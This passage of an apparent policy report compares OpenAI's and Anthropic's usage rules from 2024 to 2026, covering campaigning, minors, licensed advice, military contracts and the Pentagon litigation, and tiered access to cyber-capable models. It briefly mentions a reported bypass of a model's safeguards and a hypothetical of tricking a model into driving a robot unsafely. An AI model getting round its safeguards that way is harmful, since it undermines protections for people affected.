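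| Tailor messages to individual voters | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, within privacy rules | Prohibited |
| Invent an endorsement | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some political requests. The October 2025 Model Spec allowed the model to write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a letter meant to sway 32-year-old Black men or one that played on a neighbor's insecurities. Even if a user asked to be persuaded, such as a 41-year-old father of two daughters who wanted the model to change his mind about a candidate, it was supposed to offer general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI reasoned that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

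OpenAI says its limits on campaigning give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason would justify a temporary ban, but OpenAI has restricted political uses since 2021 and gives no date or condition for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic's approach is fairer to an honest candidate with little money, who could use Claude to write to as many voters as a rich opponent does. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, because OpenAI can spot thousands of similar campaign emails in its traffic but can't easily tell when someone lies about who sponsored them.

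Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for Anthropic's change, which its users had requested. But OpenAI has kept its ban despite having far more users, so customer demand does not always lead a company to drop a purpose rule.

### Stricter rules for minors

While OpenAI was considering looser rules for adults, families were suing chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Both families argued that the chatbot was a defective product. That argument would have been harder to make against a social platform that only carried another person's messages.

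The companies responded quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18 in November. Between those two changes, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Operators must also take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images.

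OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited exposing minors to graphic content, promoting unhealthy diets to them, shaming their bodies, and sexual or violent roleplay involving them. The November 2026 version puts child sexual abuse and teenagers' ordinary use of ChatGPT under separate headings. It explicitly covers sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images of the victim, and keeps the general ban on using OpenAI's services to endanger anyone under 18. Most of these changes clarify or extend existing rules.

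OpenAI changed its product for minors more than its policy. On 18 August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. The chatbot is not supposed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. For schoolwork, it guides students toward a solution instead of writing the essay. Parents with linked accounts can block access at certain times and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, now including signs of an eating disorder, but they cannot read the conversations.

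In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that with the launch, OpenAI admits it knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. The argument is persuasive when applied to a chatbot that claims to have feelings for its user, since that can mislead people of any age, but less so when applied to sexual or violent material, which many adults want to read and can judge for themselves.

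The teen version also depends on OpenAI's ability to tell who is a teenager. A Crítica reports that the company has been working on systems to estimate users' ages. An incorrect estimate could give an adult the restricted version or a child the version for adults. The second mistake would be much more serious if OpenAI ever released its adult mode.

Anthropic has mainly made its rules on minors more explicit. Its 2024 policy banned fetishizing minors, and the current one adds that the ban covers fiction and roleplay. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law. Businesses that let minors use Claude through their own products must follow additional guidelines.

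### Who may offer licensed advice

The version of OpenAI's policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibited using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Some news outlets then reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI had restricted such advice since February 2023, and a copy of the policy printed on 3 October 2025 already contained the clause.

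The wording was confusing, however, because a usage policy binds users. A tenant who asked ChatGPT whether an eviction notice was valid could have wondered whether the question broke the rules. The November 2026 text instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional. The tenant can ask, but a startup that sells an AI eviction adviser must involve a lawyer and may not imply that the AI has professional credentials.

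Baker Donelson, a US law firm, compared OpenAI's 2025 clause to Anthropic's August 2025 revision and to new state laws. One of those laws, California's AB 3030, has applied since January 2025 to AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information. The clinic must say that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message.

The comparison with Anthropic is only partly right. Anthropic already required professional review in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced that the requirement applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it removed a check for business customers that had been following the old text.

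OpenAI also widened its rule on automation. Its 2025 policy prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as housing, credit and migration without human review. The 2026 version also covers high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions. The old wording left a gap because AI agents can now carry out tasks as well as give recommendations. For example, an agent could do serious harm by filing a visa application with a mistake in it, even if it made no decision.

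### Human review, disclosure and machinery

Anthropic's current requirements are more detailed than OpenAI's. They cover recommendations in 11 areas, including law, medicine, insurance, housing, employment and education. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it or carries it out. The business must also tell the affected person that it used AI, though it does not have to name Claude.

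Suppose an insurance company uses Claude to assess a homeowner's claim for storm damage. If Claude recommends paying the whole claim, the company can pay without human review where the law allows. If Claude recommends paying half, someone trained in assessing claims must check the recommendation first, because Anthropic does not count a reduced payment as favorable. General information about how storm insurance works requires neither review nor disclosure. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt someone.

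Anthropic's rules on the use of AI at work mostly gave examples about hiring in 2024, and now expressly cover promotions, shifts, pay and discipline. But it has loosened its rules on the media. As Rijo points out, Anthropic no longer treats automatically published news as a high-risk use, so a website can publish Claude's articles without an editor reading them. The rules against false and misleading information still apply, but an editor might have caught an honest mistake that does not break them.

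Anthropic has also written requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. Examples include delivery robots, factory presses and devices that give patients drugs. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic's service, it must stop or stay in a safe state. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits such as maximum speed, force or dose.

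That last requirement is the most useful because it does not rely on Claude behaving well. If someone tricks the model into ordering a warehouse robot to drive too fast, a speed limiter in the robot will still limit its speed. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. Social platforms never needed rules like these because posts cannot operate machinery.

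### Cruelty toward a model

Anthropic's 2026 policy also forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The June 2024 version had no such rule. Anthropic has said it does not know whether its models have any moral status, and in August 2025 it let some versions of Claude end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' welfare.

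The policy does not define "sustained" or "needless". A programmer who swears at Claude after a failed test presumably doesn't break the rule, nor does a novelist who has Claude play a mistreated prisoner, because the cruelty serves the story. The rule seems aimed at people who spend hours tormenting the model for fun.

Earlier internet rules offer little precedent for protecting a model from abuse. Providers banned harassment because it hurt other users, and they banned attacks on equipment because people depended on it. YouTube's one-page list of rules already banned animal cruelty in 2006, and such bans come closer because they concern victims who cannot have accounts or complain. But there is little doubt that animals can suffer, while it is an open question whether Claude can. YouTube was also removing videos of cruelty that happened elsewhere, whereas abuse of a model takes place on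 Anthropic's own service.

The rule is still a reasonable precaution, since few people need to be cruel to a chatbot for hours, but the penalty can be too harsh. Someone who depends on Claude for work would lose a great deal if Anthropic closed their account over conduct that may have hurt nobody. Ending the conversation or sending a warning would usually be enough.

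## Military, intelligence and police use, 2024 to 2026

Most customers are subject to the same rules on campaigning, minors and professional advice, but governments can often negotiate their own rules. Since 2024, several of the largest AI developers have opened their models to armies and intelligence agencies that their earlier policies excluded.

### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version issued that day removed "military and warfare" but still prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, or to develop or use weapons. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's policy update signals for the future of AI and military* (2024) called this a move from a blanket ban to specific prohibitions. Using the service to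 translate an army supply manual, for example, might have broken the old policy but not the new one, while using it to help aim artillery would have broken both.

OpenAI said at the time that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that created ARPANET. Later that year OpenAI suggested that its models could also help with logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm, and promised to review any such work internally.

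By late 2025 OpenAI's public policy included the review, prohibiting use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI had therefore loosened a rule on what its models could be used for and later added a review requirement. It also kept its weapons ban, which by July 2026 explicitly covered developing, buying or using any weapon, including conventional ones.

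### Meta and Google

The usage policy for Meta's Llama models banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 Meta said it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta kept the ban for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than China's.

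A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version of Llama. Meta said this broke its policy, but the company had no way to take the model back. The exception therefore mattered most to American contractors, whose lawyers would have taken the ban seriously.

Google's AI principles are not a usage policy, because they bind Google rather than its customers, but the 2018 version limited what the company could offer a defense ministry. Written after employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, it listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together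 to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not name any forbidden application.

### Anthropic's separate terms for the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its public ban on weapons and made exceptions by contract. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets on their own.

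Anthropic could not enforce either restriction technically, so it relied on its customer's promise to follow them. It supplied special models called Claude Gov, but once they were running on military systems, it could not see the prompts, change the models or shut them down. A safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. It had little more control than the developer of an open-weight model.

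This arrangement caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Anthropic's Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on surveillance and one on autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use"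 clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

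The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei another draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

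A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or subvert. The government had never applied it to an American company before, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March.

### The case for each side

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. A contract that prohibited only unlawful surveillance might not prevent this.

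The Pentagon mainly argued that military decisions belong to an elected government and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception, which would work badly for a ship's crew under missile attack. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei had since confirmed that the company did not object. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

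These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The same reasons give less support for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat, but the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models.

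The government then argued that Anthropic might build its own moral judgments into a future model before delivering it, which testing might not reveal. But the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model, so its case depended on distrust of the company. Much of the evidence for that distrust was Anthropic's own public statements.

### Two courts and two laws

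Hegseth had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. One, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar interference by any person, and companies must challenge orders under it in a federal appeals court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the first case continued. PBS News reported in *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* that the administration then removed the label and took other steps that let employees and contractors keep using Claude. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and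 had misapplied the 2010 law. She wrote that nothing in that law let Hegseth forbid military contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

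On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at sabotage and hostile states, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

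Henderson's reading seems more natural, because a supplier that openly states its restrictions in a contract isn't hiding a defect. The majority's reading could also affect other companies. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty. A software firm negotiating with the Pentagon might reasonably decide to keep its objections private or not raise them at all.

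Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling bars the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

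Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may not return as a customer. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of that month. By December 2026 Anthropic had probably lost nearly all of this work. But the government did not break with Anthropic completely. In April, weeks after the designation, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

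In June a presidential memo also barred any supplier from disabling, degrading or modifying a delivered model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own deal on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it had asked for the same terms to be available to all AI companies, and that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

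The contract's wording is narrower than the red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive it cites requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to these standards as they exist today, so that later changes in government policy could not weaken the restrictions. Even so, the published text prohibits less than Anthropic's terms did.

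OpenAI replies that it can enforce its limits better. It runs the models only in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared engineers work with the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device. This arrangement is an advantage over a promise that the developer cannot check. But a model in the cloud could still help choose targets for a weapon that later acts alone, and a filter may not detect whether a list of names comes from a lawful investigation.

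Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, was skeptical of the terms and told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not neutral, but his doubts about the wording were reasonable.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms, in which the Pentagon agreed not to use the models for deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. This addressed the gap in the law that had worried Anthropic, although the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" make it arguable whether the terms cover information collected by accident. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

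### Principles for armies and police

In July OpenAI extended its approach to all national security and police customers. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also apply to the company's existing Pentagon work. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. It does not rule out intelligence work, offensive military operations or help with targeting, though it promises to scrutinize targeting systems more closely.

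The principles are more flexible about autonomous weapons than the red line announced in February. They do not require people to approve every action a system takes, provided that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. For example, the principles might allow a commander to order drones to attack any tank they find in a marked area during the next two hours, whereas Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably forbid it. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its Pentagon contract, but the contract's requirement that the model run only in the cloud would still be an obstacle to running it on the drones.

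The following table compares Anthropic's public policy and its earlier Pentagon terms with OpenAI's principles.

| Use | Anthropic's public policy, November 2026 | Anthropic's Pentagon terms, January 2026 | OpenAI's principles, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Prohibited if it tracks people without consent | Allowed | Not ruled out |
| Offensive cyber operations | Prohibited | Allowed | Not ruled out |
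| Weapons that select and attack targets on their own | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited without appropriate human judgment |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if unauthorized or unconstrained |

The companies also differ on police work. In 2023 Anthropic banned law enforcement use, with a few exceptions for US agencies. Its current policy instead focuses on particular activities. Users may not use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or release. The policy also bans predictive policing, facial recognition and tracking people without their consent, but permits legal research by police and courts.

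Anthropic's policy would forbid a detective from using a model to rank suspects in a series of burglaries, even if the detective checked the ranking. OpenAI could approve the same tool if the detective made the decision and remained accountable for it. Anthropic's rule protects suspects more, because a busy detective may simply accept the model's first choice. OpenAI recognizes this danger and says that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice", but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is.

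### What a published policy can show

Anthropic's clause on tailored government contracts requires only that the company judge the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. It does not list the agencies that have such contracts or what the contracts allow. The details of the Pentagon's terms became public largely because Anthropic sued. If the two sides had settled privately, someone comparing versions of the policy would have seen a ban on weapons in every version and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

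OpenAI's policy can mislead readers in a similar way. On 9 July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Provision record* logged the company's ban on developing, buying or using weapons and described it as an absolute prohibition. That is a fair reading of the clause, but the principles OpenAI had published the day before leave room for targeting and offensive operations. OpenAI must either interpret "weapons use" narrowly or exempt approved customers, and the public clause does not indicate which.

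The principles make OpenAI's policy considerably clearer, but its individual decisions will remain hard for outsiders to see. OpenAI compares its review process to common law, in which each case sets a precedent for later ones. Courts usually publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, as far as law and security allow. It could publish a short summary of each kind of use it approves or rejects without naming the agency or revealing an operation. Until companies do something like this, their public policies will be poor evidence of what governments may do, even though they are good evidence of what ordinary customers may do.

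### From a general ban to negotiated permission

OpenAI and Meta replaced a general military ban with permission for particular customers, and Anthropic used contracts to the same effect. A member of the public who asks ChatGPT or Claude to help design a missile still breaks the rules. This is closer to NSF's early practice of approving commercial projects individually than to what followed the end of NSFNET's research-only rule, when businesses could use the network without explaining why.

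For the Pentagon itself, though, the purpose rule has almost ceased to apply. An "any lawful use" clause leaves few limits beyond those the government already has to obey, and competition among suppliers helped the Pentagon obtain it. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI signed its agreement within days. Anthropic, a partial exception, gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but lost a major customer because it kept the last two.

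In 2026 Anthropic was trying to limit what the government could do with a product the government had bought, and the government could respond with penalties that no ordinary customer could impose. The 1990s offer no good parallel for this pressure, because NSF was a government agency limiting what private companies could do on a network it paid for.

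## Who may use the models and build on them, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their rules on who could use their most capable models, how customers could pass on that access, and whether customers could use the output to train other models. Governments could negotiate their own terms, but most customers had to accept the published ones.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

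In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June it began releasing each new version under two names: Fable for anyone in a supported region, and Mythos for vetted customers only.

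The current pair came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, and they cost the same. They differ in their safeguards, the automated checks on requests and answers, which are much stricter for Fable in cybersecurity and biology.

According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the previous pair, Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in software, but its safeguards sent requests for programs to exploit those flaws to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. They did the same with requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses, and with research questions in the life sciences. Anthropic had also tried to make the safeguards less disruptive. It expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions from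 the cybersecurity safeguards, and reported that the biology safeguards now reacted to harmless elementary and medical questions 85% less often than at first.

Customers who need the restricted capabilities can apply to one of two programs. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams adjusted safeguards on Mythos and on some Opus and Sonnet models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, lets professional researchers use Mythos for biology but keeps all the model's other safeguards in place.

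Suppose a hospital's security team wants to test whether an intruder could reach patient records. Anthropic's usage policy allows the team to attack the hospital's own network, but Fable's safeguards may still intervene because they can't confirm that the hospital has agreed. If the team passes verification, it can run the test with Mythos. A stranger who attacked the same hospital would break the policy whichever model they used. The rule about purpose is the same for everyone, and verification gives Anthropic some evidence of who is following it.

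Most other users seem to lose little by using Fable 5.2 instead of Mythos 5.2. Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Vetted customers give up some privacy when they use Mythos, because Anthropic by default keeps their prompts and the model's responses for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that runs the monitoring on records held in the customer's own cloud storage.

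Anthropic's programs are much narrower than OpenAI's 2020 production review, which covered every application. Anthropic vets only customers who want certain risky capabilities, so a company building a recipe app does not have to apply. The vetting disadvantages people who do legitimate security work but have trouble proving it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may need Mythos as much as a bank does, but has no security department to vouch for the request.

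### OpenAI's identity checks and exceptions

OpenAI had started checking identities a year earlier. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that organizations might soon need to verify themselves with a government ID to use the company's most advanced models through its API. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals in defensive work. OpenAI also has a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic compares with Mythos 5.2 in its published test results.

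For other prohibited uses, OpenAI's November 2026 policy allows exceptions for specific partners. OpenAI considers the partner's identity, intended use, safeguards and compliance commitments. An exception covers only that partner and that use, and may come with written conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow ordinary work without approval but require approval for dangerous work. Anthropic's division is easier for outsiders to follow because the company names the models and fields that require verification. OpenAI's exceptions clause could cover almost anything, and its only example is government security work.

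### Cybersecurity and weapons rules in 2025

The written rules on these dangers had become more detailed before the new tiers of access appeared. Anthropic's August 2025 update added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic said its models now powered many of the leading coding agents, which created new risks of malware and large-scale abuse. It still allowed defensive work, such as looking for flaws with the system owner's consent.

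The same update changed the weapons rule, although Anthropic's summary of the main changes left this out. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), the new policy specifically banned help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and with high-yield explosives. Anthropic already had a general ban on weapons, so the new wording prohibited nothing that had previously been allowed. The bigger change had come in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against such requests.

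The November 2026 version added more examples, such as software for aiming weapons and ways of arming drones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revision as clarification, based partly on misuse the company had seen over the previous year. OpenAI did not change its wording on cyberattacks between October 2025 and November 2026. Both versions prohibit breaking into other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

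On cybersecurity and weapons, the safeguards tightened more than the policies did. Every version of Anthropic's policy gave security researchers the same permission to test systems with the owners' consent, but in June 2026 the best model available without applying for access would not fully help with that work.

### Where users live and who owns their company

AI developers have restricted access by country since the early days of their APIs, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China. A company could get around these restrictions by using a subsidiary in a supported country. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to close this gap with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which bars any organization that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates.

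Anthropic banned companies majority controlled by certain countries, mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (The Decoder, *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told the news agency AFP that no major US AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before (Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*).

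Anthropic worried that companies answering to authoritarian governments might pose a security risk, and that they might use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American firms. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

In November 2026 many Russian news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared archived versions of Anthropic's regional rules, found the May and November texts identical, and dates the rule to 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic mentioned the regional rules when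 it announced its new usage policy, which did take effect that week.

As Meduza and EconoTimes describe them, the rules would apply to the following users like this.

| User | May they use Claude? |
|---|---|
| Anyone located in Shanghai | No |
| A Russian citizen in Berlin who works for a German company | Yes |
| A German citizen in Berlin who works for a company registered in Moscow | No |
| A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese company | No |
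| A Singapore company in which a Chinese investor owns 40% and has no control | Yes |

None of these tests depends on citizenship, but some users believe that Anthropic's enforcement does. Meduza reported in October that people said they had lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users described the same thing happening with a Chinese passport, while others had shown one and kept their accounts. Anthropic may check users' identity after they connect from an unsupported region, so some of these users could have lost access because of where they were. If Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of location, it will sometimes shut out emigrants whom its rules allow.

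### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control law to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer could make its safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted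 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations with the government's approval, and customers were using Fable 5 widely again by August.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the weakness, and the government did not publish its evidence. But even if the weakness was serious, a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy, because an American could use the same technique. The ban probably targeted foreigners because export controls are built around nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality, which few consumer internet services had ever needed to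 know.

### Outside tools and consumer subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude to most individuals for a flat monthly fee and to software developers by the token. The flat fee is good value for heavy users, so some people connected their subscriptions to other companies' software instead of paying by the token for the API.

One such program was OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can run commands and manage tasks for its user. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed after Anthropic complained about the trademark. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* reports that Anthropic revised its consumer terms on 18 February 2026. Subscribers could use their Claude log-in credentials with Anthropic's own products but not with other developers' tools, which had to use the API.

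The dispute was mainly about cost. An agent can work all night, so it can use far more tokens than a person who types questions and reads the answers. At Fable 5.2's API price of $8 per million input tokens, an agent that read 10 million tokens in a day would cost $80 for input alone. Anthropic limits subscribers' usage, but it set subscription prices assuming that few would reach the limits every day.

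The November 2026 usage policy made this a general rule by prohibiting services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is sending them. The rule also helps Anthropic monitor for abuse, since it can't easily identify an abusive user behind a subscription that hundreds of strangers share. But the rule applies equally to someone who runs OpenClaw at home on a personal subscription and isn't hiding their identity, and cost better explains that part.

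### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Many developers buy access to OpenAI's models indirectly, through a model router, which sends each request to one of several companies' models, or an AI gateway, which passes all of a business's requests through a single point. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required anyone who gives third parties direct access to its models to get its approval first. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved providers must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement with other services.

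OpenAI does not require approval for applications that merely use its models to power their features, such as a language school's app that uses GPT to correct students' essays. A company needs approval if it sells its customers a key for sending GPT any request they like. The rule is less clear about a chat app that lets people pick from a dozen models and type anything, because the app's main feature is direct access to the models.

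Miao Zheng argued on the Chinese business site Huxiu in October that OpenAI's main concern was lost revenue. Some Chinese resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge only 5% to 30% of OpenAI's prices. In an audit Miao cites, models bought through such resellers performed up to 47% worse than the official versions, and about 46% of identity tests could not confirm that the model was the one advertised.

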